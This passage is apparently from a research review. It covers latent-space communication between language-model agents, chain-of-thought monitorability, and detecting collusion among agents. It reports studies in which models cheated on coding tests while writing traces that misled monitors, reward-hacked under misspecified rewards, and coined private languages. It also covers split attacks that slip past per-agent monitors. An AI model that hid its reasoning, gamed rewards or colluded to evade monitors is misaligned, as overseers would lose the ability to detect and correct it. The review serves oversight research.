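In Ramesh and Li's method, agent A sends agent B a single activation, which is a list of numbers. B pauses after layer 26 while processing the last token of its prompt. The program combines B's activation b with the activation a that A computed at the same point in its own prompt, and B continues from the result. Ramesh and Li tried adding a and b, averaging them, and replacing b with a. The method needs no training, and the two models can differ as long as they represent text in similar ways. An optional linear map between two models' activations, trained on 3,072 ordinary sentences, raised some scores and lowered others.

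In one test, A reads that Alice is at the Acropolis of Athens, and B has to say which country she is in. Two copies of Llama 3.2-3B never got this right without communication. They scored 69% with text and 78% with replacement, close to the 84% of a single agent that had both prompts. B needed only one fact, which one activation could carry. Tests of general knowledge and reasoning gave more mixed results, and each used only 100 questions. The larger of the two models in those tests scored 20% alone on four-option law questions, where guessing would score 25%, so some of the improvements may come from getting the model to answer in the expected format.

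*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called Interlat. Agent A writes a plan, and the program sends agent B the last-layer hidden state for each token. B reads these states through a small adapter, and both B and the adapter need training. Part of that training rewards B for responding differently to hidden states from the right task than to those from a wrong one. Du and colleagues then trained another model to produce as few as eight hidden states directly, without writing a plan, which made communication up to 24 times faster.

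Du and colleagues tested Interlat on Alfworld, a text game about household tasks. On tasks in familiar settings, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 70.5% of the time with hidden states, 64.3% with the plan as text and 62.1% with no message. With hidden states from a different task it succeeded 61.4% of the time, so the receiving model was using the content. A stronger baseline, a model they had fine-tuned on written plans, scored 67.1% on the same Alfworld tasks and beat Interlat on competition mathematics by 38.4% to 36.9%. Interlat also worked across model families, as a Llama receiver did about as well with hidden states from a Qwen model as with those from a Llama model.

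*Thought Communication in Multiagent Collaboration* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes ThoughtComm, a method that collects the states of all the agents before they communicate. A trained network extracts what the researchers call latent thoughts from these states, identifies which are shared and which belong to a single agent, and gives each agent the relevant ones. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, the method can recover both the thoughts and the pattern of sharing without labels. They also report better collaboration on synthetic and real-world benchmarks. Knowing which agents hold which thoughts could help an overseer with attribution, but somebody would still have to interpret the thoughts, which are lists of numbers.

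### Sending whole caches between copies of a model

LatentMAS, from Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, replaces the reasoning trace as well as the message. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in turn, and only the solver writes text. Each of the others feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, after a conversion:

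e = h · W_a, where W_a ≈ W_out⁺ · W_in.

W_in is the model's table of embeddings, and W_out⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W_out, the closest approximation to its inverse. The conversion brings the hidden state into the range of numbers that the first layer normally receives. After repeating this for up to 80 steps without producing text, the agent passes on its whole cache, which covers both its input and these steps. The method needs no training, but all the agents must run on the same model.

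Zou and colleagues calculate that one silent step of Qwen3-8B could in theory replace 377 tokens of text. Accuracy stopped improving between 40 and 80 steps. Across nine benchmarks and several models, a chain of agents exchanging internal states scored on average 2.8 points higher than the same chain using text and ran four times as fast. The gain was 4.6 points for a hierarchical arrangement. Some individual gains were tiny, such as on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, where the chain solved one more problem with each of the two models tested.

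Whole caches can also fill the receiver's context. Rossi and colleagues split documents totaling at least 120,000 tokens among three readers running Qwen3-8B. When the readers sent their complete caches, the receiver had too little room left to answer any of the questions, which defeats the purpose of splitting the documents. In the CacheBack method, the sender measures how strongly the receiver's question attends to each part of the source and sends only the highest-scoring parts. The method needs no training, and the sender and receiver use the same model.

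### Translating a cache for a different model

Two different models store keys and values in different forms, so a cache needs translation. In Cache-to-Cache, both models read the same input, and a trained network called a fuser uses A's cache to correct B's at each layer:

new cache = B's cache + F(B's cache, A's cache).

Fu and colleagues trained the fuser on 500,000 general examples while leaving both models unchanged. Each pair of models needs its own fuser. For two models of about half a billion parameters each, the fuser had 478 million parameters.

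Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, reduced this from 956 megabytes to 39 by passing both caches through a narrow shared layer, and accuracy rose. A version called LCF-X also works when the two agents have read different texts. It condenses A's cache into one summary for each attention head, which B can use at any position, but it requires the two models to have the same number of layers and the same cache shape. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, removed that restriction with XKV, a translator that condenses both agents' caches, so that what B receives depends on what its own cache already contains. They tested XKV on all nine pairings of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model.

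Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, first train a translator to reproduce the cache that the receiving model would have computed from the sending model's text, then train it further so that the receiving model gives the right answers. Each ordered pair of models needs its own translator. Across six pairs of Qwen3 models, receivers that never saw the question solved 82% to 91% of school maths problems from the translated cache alone.

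Chen and colleagues tested how much of a sender's cache the receiver needs. They ran two copies of Qwen3-4B, one as sender and one as receiver, and blanked out parts of the sender's cache, which has 288 groups of keys and values. When the receiver could see the maths problem, it scored 88.3% with 10 groups and 91.7% with all 288. When it couldn't see the problem, its accuracy remained low even with 150 groups.

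### How the results compare with text

For each method, the table shows one accuracy figure, which is either a single test result or an average. The last column gives the reported saving compared with text, except for Interlat, where it gives the saving from compressing the messages.

| Method | Models | Test | Text | Internal states | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged activations | Llama 3.2-3B to Llama 3.1-8B | School maths | 75.0% | 64.0% | over three quarters of the computation |
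| Interlat | Copies of Qwen2.5-7B | Household tasks in new settings | 62.4% | 65.4% | up to 24 times faster |
| LatentMAS | Copies of Qwen3-8B | School maths | 92.3% | 93.8% | 3.2 times faster |
| CacheBack, keeping a quarter | Copies of Qwen3-8B | Questions across many documents | 40.7% | 55.3% | 3.2 times faster |
| Cache-to-Cache | Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B | Average of four knowledge tests | 42.6% | 48.0% | 3.5 times faster |
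| LCF-X | Copies of Qwen3-0.6B | Questions with the evidence split | 20.5% | 25.3% | 5.3 times faster |
| Chen and colleagues' translator | Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-4B | Competition maths | 63.2% | 81.6% | four fifths of the computation |
| XKV | Nine pairings | Average of five sets of questions with the evidence split | 48.9% | 52.4% | 6.8 times faster |

Cache-to-Cache is faster because the sender does not have to write a message. In one test, writing the message took the sender 1,312 milliseconds, while the fuser that replaced this step took 90.

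The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because several compare a trained channel with models that were not trained to use text for the task. Fu and colleagues ran controls that show how much this matters. Qwen3-0.6B alone averaged 37.0% on the four knowledge tests. Fine-tuning it on the same data, without a second model, raised this to 41.5%, close to the 42.6% it reached with text messages. A fuser between two copies of Qwen3-0.6B raised the average to 46.4%, and a fuser from a different model raised it to 48.0%. Only about 1.6 of the 11 points gained depended on the sender being a different model.

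The LCF-X result raises the same problem. Each agent read five of ten paragraphs. The receiver answered 25.3% of the questions exactly when it had five paragraphs and a summary of the other agent's cache, but only 16.8% when it had all ten paragraphs in its prompt. The summary can't contain more evidence than the paragraphs it came from. Rossi and colleagues had trained the adapter on questions of this kind, and that training probably also made the receiver better at answering them. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with three agents, where the receiver scored 56.0% with translated caches and 35.9% with all the documents in its prompt.

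### Replacing the transmitted state to test its effect

Better accuracy alone doesn't show that agent B used what agent A had worked out, because the cache might help simply by giving B something of the right form to attend to. In 2026, two teams tested this by giving B a cache that A had produced from a different problem. That cache has the right form but the wrong content, so if B does equally well with it, the right cache's content isn't what helped.

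Zhang and Emu, in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, applied the test to LatentMAS. They compared B's accuracy with no message, with a message about another problem of similar length, and with the right message. The total effect of communicating then splits exactly into two parts:

right − none = (other − none) + (right − other).

The first part is the effect of receiving any message of this kind, and the second is the effect of the message's content. The figures below are in percentage points.

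| Test | Model | Total effect | Any message | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Qwen3-4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| School maths | Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Science questions | Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
| Science questions | Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |

For Qwen3-4B on school maths, two larger effects nearly cancel out, leaving a total effect near zero. For Qwen3-8B on competition maths, most of the benefit remained when the message was about a different problem. Zhang and Emu also let B produce a message for itself with the same amount of computation. In that test, B's own message was no better than none, so a separate agent did add something, though what it added had little to do with the problem. With only 40 to 100 problems per test, many of these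 effects could be due to chance.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) reports a larger audit that varied whether B needed A's information. In the tests where it did, A read a list that paired four invented names with four invented words, and B had to say which name went with a given word. With A's cache, Qwen3-8B was right in all 1,500 attempts. With a cache from a list that didn't contain the answer, it was right 24% of the time, about what guessing would give. With a cache from another question's list, its accuracy fell to 11%, because B usually gave the answer that fit the wrong list. Two other sizes of Qwen3 and Microsoft's phi-4 had similar results. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored about 85% with the right cache.

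The same caches made almost no difference on ordinary benchmarks, where B can see the whole question. Each figure here is an average over 2,500 answers from Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Right cache | Cache from another question |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Science questions | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Medical questions | 75.2% | 74.8% |

Cheng and colleagues set the smallest difference that would matter at 2.8 points, the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. They ruled out an effect of content that large in all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark. The only clear effect was 1.5 points, for Qwen3-4B on school maths, where Zhang and Emu had also found a benefit. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, they detected no benefit but couldn't rule one out.

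B did need a cache of the right form. Filling it with zeros lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the medical questions by 14.7 points, and filling it with random numbers lowered accuracy to almost zero. Comparing the right cache only with the zero-filled one would have made A's reasoning appear to add nearly 15 points.

Cheng and colleagues also ran the test with invented names on two other systems. With Cache-to-Cache, the receiver was right 23% of the time whether or not the cache came from the right list. The test is harsh for a method designed for two models that read the same input, and the result doesn't show that the method's reported gains are false. With KVComm, which sends the caches of only some layers, the receiver was right 32% of the time with the right cache and 23% with the wrong one. When the receiver's prompt included the list as text, accuracy was close to 100% in both cases.

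These audits don't undermine the time savings, which come from not having to write text. But when B has the whole question, small improvements on benchmarks are weak evidence that A's thoughts helped. Tests where B lacked information, such as Alice's location or the maths problem itself, provide stronger evidence. As with hidden profiles, communication matters most when agents know different things. Neither audit swapped text messages between problems in the same way, so they don't show that text conveys useful reasoning any better on these benchmarks.

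### What remains in the log

When agents communicate through LatentMAS, the readable record consists of each agent's instructions, the original question and the final answer. The planner, critic and refiner leave no text. If the solver gives a wrong answer, an overseer can't see whether the planner chose a bad method or the critic missed an error. Cheng and colleagues list the lack of a readable transcript as a drawback of the method. Zou and colleagues offer a debug mode that converts the latent steps into text, but an overseer would need a way to check that the conversion is accurate.

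Storing the caches for the three readers, with 120,000 tokens between them, would take about 18 gigabytes per question. Since the silent steps involve no random choice, an overseer could instead store the inputs and the exact version of the model, and recompute the caches when needed. The overseer could then run tests like those in the audits, such as replacing one agent's cache to see whether the final answer changes. These tests could help with attribution, but they wouldn't explain the reasoning.

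Some of the other methods leave more readable text. In the uncompressed form of Interlat, the sender writes a plan in ordinary tokens before the program sends the hidden states, so a developer could save the plan. With CacheBack, a developer could log the passages the sender selected, which would show what evidence the receiver got. Neither record is complete, because the numbers sent may also carry information that isn't in the text.

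No developer is publicly known to use this kind of communication in a product. Liu and colleagues write that deployed multi-agent systems coordinate exclusively in natural language. Companies do reuse stored caches to avoid processing the same text twice, but Liu distinguishes this from sending caches as messages. The methods have attracted some commercial interest. Researchers at Alibaba, Meta and NVIDIA worked on several of them, and the inventors of Latent Cache Flow have applied for a patent. Ramesh and Li point out that the methods require access to a model's internals, so anyone who rents a model through an ordinary programming interface can't use them. A company that runs its own models has that access, and could switch its agents from text to caches without users noticing any difference in the final answers.

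## Experiments on what a written trace reveals, and how training changes it

Agents that exchange text instead of caches give an overseer something to read, but the text is useful only if it reflects what the agents are doing. Researchers have mostly studied whether it does by testing one model at a time. Their findings also matter for groups, because a group's record consists largely of individual traces, and sharing a trace can't add anything its writer left out.

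### Measuring how much a trace reveals

The easier method is to have another model grade traces for legibility and coverage. When Emmons and colleagues did this for five models in 2025, average scores ranged from 97% to nearly 100% for legibility and from 95% to 99% for coverage. The grader gave much lower scores to traces that the researchers had scrambled or cut, so the high scores weren't simply due to lenient grading. But a trace may still look complete when it leaves out something that influenced the answer. Emmons and colleagues recommend using the scores to check models' default behaviour and call for separate tests of models that try to evade monitors.

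The more expensive method is to change one detail in the prompt and see whether the traces reflect its effect. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, let p₁ be the probability that the model gives a certain answer when the detail is in the prompt, and p₀ the probability when it isn't. If the detail makes the answer more likely, it must have influenced at least a fraction

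R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the cases in which the model gives that answer. Z is the fraction of traces in those cases that use the detail in their reasoning, and the monitorability score is

M = min(1, Z / R).

Suppose a model makes the right diagnosis 50% of the time when the prompt includes the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. Then R is 20%. If only 1% of the traces reason about the patient's sex, M is 0.05. The score applies to a set of traces, because nobody can tell which individual answers would have been different. A model could also get a perfect score by describing every detail as influential.

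An overseer may care less about why a model gave an answer than about what the answer does, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. For that purpose, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask how much a trace improves on the prompt alone. They prove that the gain in accuracy for the best possible monitor is at most

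√(2I),

where I is the information that the trace adds about the property, measured with natural logarithms. A trace that adds 0.02 units can therefore raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. Real monitors gain less, either because they misunderstand how the model uses its trace or because they misjudge the behaviour that the trace points to. A better monitor can reduce both kinds of error, but it can't recover information that the trace doesn't contain.

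### When a model needs its trace

A model may not need its trace for an easy question, but a hard one takes more steps than it can perform while producing a single token, so it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner et al., 2025) argued that monitors can rely on traces in such cases, because a model that has to reason in text to misbehave can't leave that reasoning out. In the paper's tests, monitorability was perfect or nearly perfect when the model needed its trace. Earlier monitoring failures had come from tasks where nobody had shown that the model needed one.

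In October 2026, Bürger and colleagues reported failures even when the model needed its trace to reach the answer. They point out that the particular factor the overseer cares about can still influence the answer without passing through the trace. For example, a model may need the trace to convert a patient's blood results into familiar units, but consider the patient's age only when it gives the diagnosis.

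They had Qwen3-8B classify patients by 10 thyroid conditions in one test and 48 other illnesses in another, and match athletes with 14 Olympic sports in a third. They counted a trace as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without one. For each detail about a patient or athlete, they sampled up to 2,000 traces with it in the prompt and 2,000 without. In the thyroid test, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required a trace, and an entry marked "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either detail. In the other medical test, the traces also rarely mentioned the influence of sex and age.

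These details might have affected the answer only at the last step, like the age in the example. To check, Bürger and colleagues took traces that the model had written without the detail and found the point where it settled on an answer. They then added the detail to the prompt, kept the trace unchanged, and had the model answer. The patient's sex had only about 7% of its usual effect, and the thyroxine entry about 14%. The details must therefore have had most of their influence by changing what the model wrote in the trace, even though the trace didn't mention them.

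Bürger and colleagues suspect that traces become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the monitored property. A long plan to sabotage a project might require this, but a slight bias would not. They haven't tested this idea, and their experiments used harmless details and models with at most 31 billion parameters. Like the patient's sex, a peer's opinion in a group could shift an agent's reasoning without the agent mentioning it.

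### Right answers with performative or invalid traces

A trace can also mislead a reader about when the model found its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step of a trace, they converted the model's hidden states into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had to answer immediately. They counted the model as committed to the right answer once that answer's probability passed 30%, and checked whether the trace had stated the answer yet. Commitment and statement matched at only 61.9% of steps on average. The match rate depended heavily on the task, from 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a logic test to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning test.

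In 58.0% of about 168,000 mismatches, the probability had stopped changing but the trace still read as deliberation. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of such steps, accuracy barely changed. These results show that a long trace is weak evidence of long deliberation. An agent that reads a peer's trace could easily make the mistake of trusting an answer more because several paragraphs of apparent checking precede it. The results don't show that the models were pretending, since the method would also count a mismatch if a person guessed an answer and then wrote out the argument for it.

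It is also hard to check in ordinary prose whether a trace is a valid argument for its answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* using artificial arithmetic problems for which a program stores every quantity and which others it depends on. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters each, on problems of up to 15 operations and tested them on problems of up to 23. One model, trained only on valid traces, answered 58.0% of the hardest problems correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

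Some of these errors are minor, because a step fails the check if it uses the wrong quantity, even when that quantity happens to equal the right one. But other models were trained on deliberately defective traces, and those results are harder to dismiss.

| Traces used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 60.1% |
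| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 17.4% |

None of the traces that the last two models wrote passed the check. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, so swapped traces were almost useless on the hardest problems, but lightly shuffled ones worked as well as valid ones. Puduppully and colleagues note that a model may still have reasoned usefully inside when its trace is invalid. Models this small show little about how often large ones write invalid traces, but they do show that a trace can help the model that wrote it without being an argument anyone else could follow.

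### Five conditions for monitoring

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), Davies and Bearman arranged these problems as a chain of five conditions, each with an indicator that they want developers to report.

| Condition | What can break it | What developers should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The trace exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | Reasoning in internal states | Raw traces and design details, for qualified outsiders |
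| People can read it | Drift into compressed or unusual language | Legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the model's computation | Justifications added afterwards, or text that hides or fails to describe the reasoning | Scores on several kinds of faithfulness test |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | A weak monitor, or one that colludes with the model | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
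| The trace adds to what actions reveal | Poor traces, or better monitoring of actions | Detection rates with and without the trace |

If several indicators worsen together, the earliest one shows where monitoring first failed. Emmons and colleagues could find nearly perfect legibility while Bürger and colleagues found serious omissions because their studies tested different links in the chain. A trace can pass the first two conditions and fail the third.

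Davies and Bearman found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had together reported all of the indicators, but each company had reported only some of them. The companies' tests differ too much to compare closely, but all three say that their newest models are harder to monitor or raise similar concerns. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model can do many more tasks without a trace than its predecessors could, and it has more control over what its traces contain. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than past models, though it still found the traces legible and informative.

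### How training alters what a model writes

A common method of reinforcement learning samples several attempts at a task and compares each one's reward with the average. If A is the difference for one attempt, the training step changes the model's weights in proportion to

A × Σₜ ∇ log π(zₜ | the prompt and earlier tokens),

where π is the probability that the model gives to a token, ∇ is the direction in the weights that raises it, and z₁, z₂ and so on are the tokens of the attempt. An attempt that does better than average becomes more likely in full. The sum runs over the trace as well as the output, so training changes the trace even if the developer grades only the output.

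The most obvious danger comes from grading the trace directly. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that monitors reading models' traces could reliably catch cheating on coding tasks. But when training penalised traces that revealed the cheating, models could learn to hide their intentions and keep cheating.

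Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write short programs that had to pass two visible tests, while a third, hidden test checked whether the programs worked in general. A monitor read the model's traces, and the model lost reward if the monitor flagged it for exploiting the visible tests. The model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then returned to cheating with traces that misled the monitor.

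Judges rated the traces from this run as perfectly legible. In a similar experiment with mathematics problems, the penalty raised the coverage score from 2.13 to 3.27 out of 4, although the monitor's accuracy fell. The traces looked like honest attempts, with correct intermediate steps, but the model then gave an answer that exploited a flaw in the grading. Rubric scores can therefore improve while traces become a worse guide to what the model does.

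Training can make traces less informative even when it doesn't penalize them. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, studied how rewarding outputs alone affects traces. The same weights produce both, so a model that learns not to mention something in its answers may stop mentioning it in its traces. The output also depends on the trace before it, so traces that lead to acceptable-looking outputs become more common. Anwar and colleagues found signs of such a change in mathematics and in translating theorems into computer-checkable form, where training on the task reward alone made traces less informative and monitors less accurate.

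Developers have also graded traces by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the models it used to grade training attempts had been able to see the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader with this access scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found that the access had no easily measurable effect on the grades, and that its monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly accepts that the damage was probably small, but argues that average scores might not reveal the loss of rare and important disclosures. Suppose a model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and got a lower grade each time. That would be only one or two of every 100,000 attempts overall, but over a very large training run the model might learn to stop mentioning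 the goal. The reviewer puts the probability of such an outcome at about 3%.

Anthropic has had the same problem on a larger scale. A technical error exposed the traces in about 8% of training attempts for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that an earlier error also affected Opus 4.6, and that a miscommunication exposed traces in Opus 4. The review of OpenAI's case warns against focusing only on these accidents, because spillover may do more damage, and new models that learn from older models' outputs may inherit their habits.

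Rewards can also favour behaviour the developer didn't intend. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three models on rewards that contradicted the instructions. One task asked for a response within a word limit but rewarded responses that exceeded it. Another asked for a fair comparison of two equally good responses but rewarded a preference for the one by Google's Gemini. The third asked for working programs but rewarded those that passed some tests and failed others. The models produced the unintended behaviour 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the intended reward. A monitor based on GPT-5.6 Luna flagged only 18% of these outputs, although training had not penalised the traces.

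In the word-limit task, traces discussed how to stay within the limit, but responses were up to three times the limit. In some coding runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code". Yan and Hewitt argue that a model mostly reasons about its prompt, while training can teach it a different habit without any mention of the reward. Monitoring remained poor on average when they removed the word limit from the instructions, so it can fail even when the habit doesn't conflict with the prompt. These rewards were deliberately extreme, so the 18% is not an estimate of how often monitors catch the subtler mistakes in real training.

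Both teams found ways to make traces more informative. Yan and Hewitt had a model compare attempts that had earned different rewards and infer which behaviour earned more. They then restarted training with this description in some of the prompts, and taught the model to reason the same way when the description was absent. After this, the monitor flagged 85% of the unwanted outputs. The unwanted behaviour fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method mainly made it easier to detect. The method also caused some false alarms about models trained on the intended reward.

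Anwar and colleagues instead added a reward for traces that make the model's own output easier to predict. For an output o and its trace z, the reward depends on

log π(o | z) − log (average of π(o | zₖ)),

where the average covers the traces of all the attempts at the same problem. A trace scores well if it leads specifically to its own output. With this reward, cheating disappeared from the programming task, never developed in mathematics and fell in the theorem task, even though the penalty from the monitor remained in place.

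### Traces that other agents read

In these experiments, a trace affected the task reward only through the answer that its writer went on to give. Now suppose agents A and B train together, B reads A's trace, and both receive a reward for the team's result. Let a be A's trace and b everything B writes after reading it. The training step for A's trace still has the form

(the team's reward − the average) × ∇ log π(a),

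but the team's reward now depends on b, and b depends on a. If a certain wording in A's trace helps B choose well, it becomes more likely, even if it made no difference to A's own answer. Training therefore shapes the trace as it would shape any message. This doesn't require anyone to have intended the trace as a message, only that B reads it and that the reward depends on what B does.

This reward doesn't depend on whether the overseer understands the trace, so the trace becomes easier for a person to follow only if what helps B also helps people. B may need complete steps, explicit assumptions and clear results, which would push A towards the kind of text an overseer wants. Or A and B may develop an effective shorthand that outsiders can't read.

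When agents learn to communicate from scratch, the need to succeed together doesn't favour a language that outsiders can understand. Suppose one agent has to tell another which of ten pictures it means, using ten signals that have no meaning at the start. There are 3,628,800 ways to give each picture its own signal, and a pair that has learned any of them can succeed every time. An outsider who knows the rules still has to work out which code the pair uses. Philosophers and computer scientists have long studied such signalling games. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) notes that researchers who train agents in them have frequently found private protocols that suit the task but are opaque to people. Attempts to translate these protocols into ordinary language remain unreliable.

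Language models learn a shared language from human text, but later training can erode it. *Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes language drift, in which a model trained only for reward on a task gradually loses the grammar and meanings of ordinary language. Developers can slow this drift by training only some of the weights or penalising departures from the original model's language. When the writer and reader are copies that learn together, a change in usage that both adopt does not hurt the team's performance. Keeping to widely known words is more useful when the reader is an unfamiliar model or the readers keep changing.

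### Evidence that readers make traces clearer

Training a model alone does not specifically reward it for writing traces that help readers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two much smaller models the opening portions of 84,396 traces from 12 open models. The smaller models continued the reasoning and answered. Usefulness was measured by their accuracy, averaged over portions of every length, using only problems that the larger models had solved. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 at 81%, ranked 11th in usefulness. But more accurate models were not consistently less useful. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third in usefulness. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness across the 12 models was only −0.39, a weaker pattern than the paper's summary suggests.

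Useful traces tended to be long and repetitive, but the ranking held up reasonably well when Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length and for answers that appeared early. They also found that, in mathematics and logic, traces that weaker models could continue were generally easier for weak monitors to verify. The link was weaker for factual questions. On procedural tasks, training models to write traces that help their peers might therefore also help an overseer's monitor.

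The reward that Anwar and colleagues used is a closer test, because the reader is a copy of the model. The model is rewarded for traces from which that copy can predict the output. Coverage rose from 1.67 to 2.60 on the programming task and from 0.97 to 2.47 on the theorem task, compared with training that had the monitor's penalty but not this reward. Legibility stayed close to 4, so the model didn't raise coverage by inventing a private code.

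A model could try to earn the reward by repeating its answer in the trace. Anwar and colleagues tested this by explaining to GPT-OSS-120B that the evaluator rewarded predictable answers. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%, but only about 1% showed an explicit attempt to exploit the grading. The test covered one model over 500 steps, and the reward was for predictability rather than a team's success.

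Chen and colleagues trained agents on hidden-profile tasks and rewarded them for informing each other. The agents disclosed more of their private facts, but the training targeted their messages, and their reasoning traces remained private.

The choice of language and partners seems to matter too. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents learned a human-defined language while learning to chase prey. When a researcher inserted a message that prey was to the north, the agents became more likely to go north. They responded less clearly to "west", partly because they already tended to go that way. Earlier work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that mixed pairs of people and language models settled on conventions closer to human ones. Having a person among the readers may therefore help keep a group's language understandable to outsiders.

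### Evidence that readers make traces terser and more private

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had one model describe a picture so that another could pick it out from ten. When the description could be only one word, GPT-4o invented 14% of its words for photographs, 46% for flags and 64% for scenes of geometric shapes. An outsider can guess the meaning of some invented words, such as "Surfdog", but not others, such as "blorple". When the limit was two words or more, GPT-4o almost never invented words unless told to develop a new language.

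When Carmeli and colleagues did ask for a concise language, it worked better than ordinary English for flags and photographs. With descriptions of about ten characters, GPT-4o pairs identified 89% of flags, compared with 79% in English. The instructions asked only for brevity, but a reader that didn't know about the invented language still did worse, by about 10 to 15 percentage points on flags and 30 to 40 on geometric scenes.

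The researchers also asked models to invent languages that an outside observer would find hard to follow. Two copies of GPT-4o that developed their languages separately still identified up to 71% of flags and 60% of photographs, compared with 10% by guessing. That was about 30 points better than the best pairs of different models. Similar models can apparently guess some of each other's inventions, which gives groups of copies an advantage over an outside monitor.

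These results came from prompting alone, so they show that models are capable of private language, but not that training on team rewards would produce it. Earlier work by Vaduguru and colleagues suggests that models need an incentive to be brief, since they developed efficient conventions when training rewarded both success and shorter messages. Real systems often provide that incentive, because every token in a trace takes time and money to write and read. A limit on trace length could therefore affect an overseer's ability to understand traces more than the decision to share them would.

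A trace can also help another model without being informative to a monitor, even if it is in plain English. Yan and Hewitt gave traces from their trained models to copies without that training. In the word-limit task, ordinary-looking traces that listed many topics led these copies to exceed the limit about as often as traces that stated this aim. Each topic looked harmless, but covering them all made the response too long. If B reads such a trace, it may act on a tendency that A learned in training and that neither B nor the monitor has recognised.

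*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* proposes testing agents on shared events and certifying the terms they apply in the same way. Agents that reasoned only with certified terms disagreed 72% to 96% less in simulations, and 51% less in a test with fine-tuned language models. Repeating the tests can also show when a term's meaning has drifted. But agents could agree on a term that people misunderstand, so an overseer would need to take part in the tests too.

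None of these experiments trained a team of language models on a shared reward, let its members read one another's full traces, and measured how well a monitor performed before and after training. OpenAI's measurements of unsanctioned communication during training, which came out of the July 2026 incident, address a related question. A direct test would train two teams that differ only in whether members can read each other's traces. Researchers could then give both sets of traces to people, a fixed monitor and a model from another family. If the shared traces helped all of these readers, being read by peers would have made the traces clearer. The team would have begun to develop a private language if its traces helped only copies of the trained model.

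## Experiments on detecting what a group of agents is doing

Even a perfectly faithful trace describes only one agent, and the evidence of collusion may lie in how several harmless-looking records fit together. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four analysts who recommend shares to an investment committee. Two of them have a secret stake in the same company. One praises its prospects, and the other raises sensible doubts about its competitors. Each analysis could pass a careful review. To notice that both favor the same company, an overseer would have to read them together and suspect a connection.

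Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, cite work by Makins and colleagues in which an attack split across several copies of a model got past monitors that checked each copy separately, unless the defender knew which copies belonged together. Overseers often won't know this. Among n agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which is 11 for four agents, 247 for eight and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

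### Who, from when, and toward what

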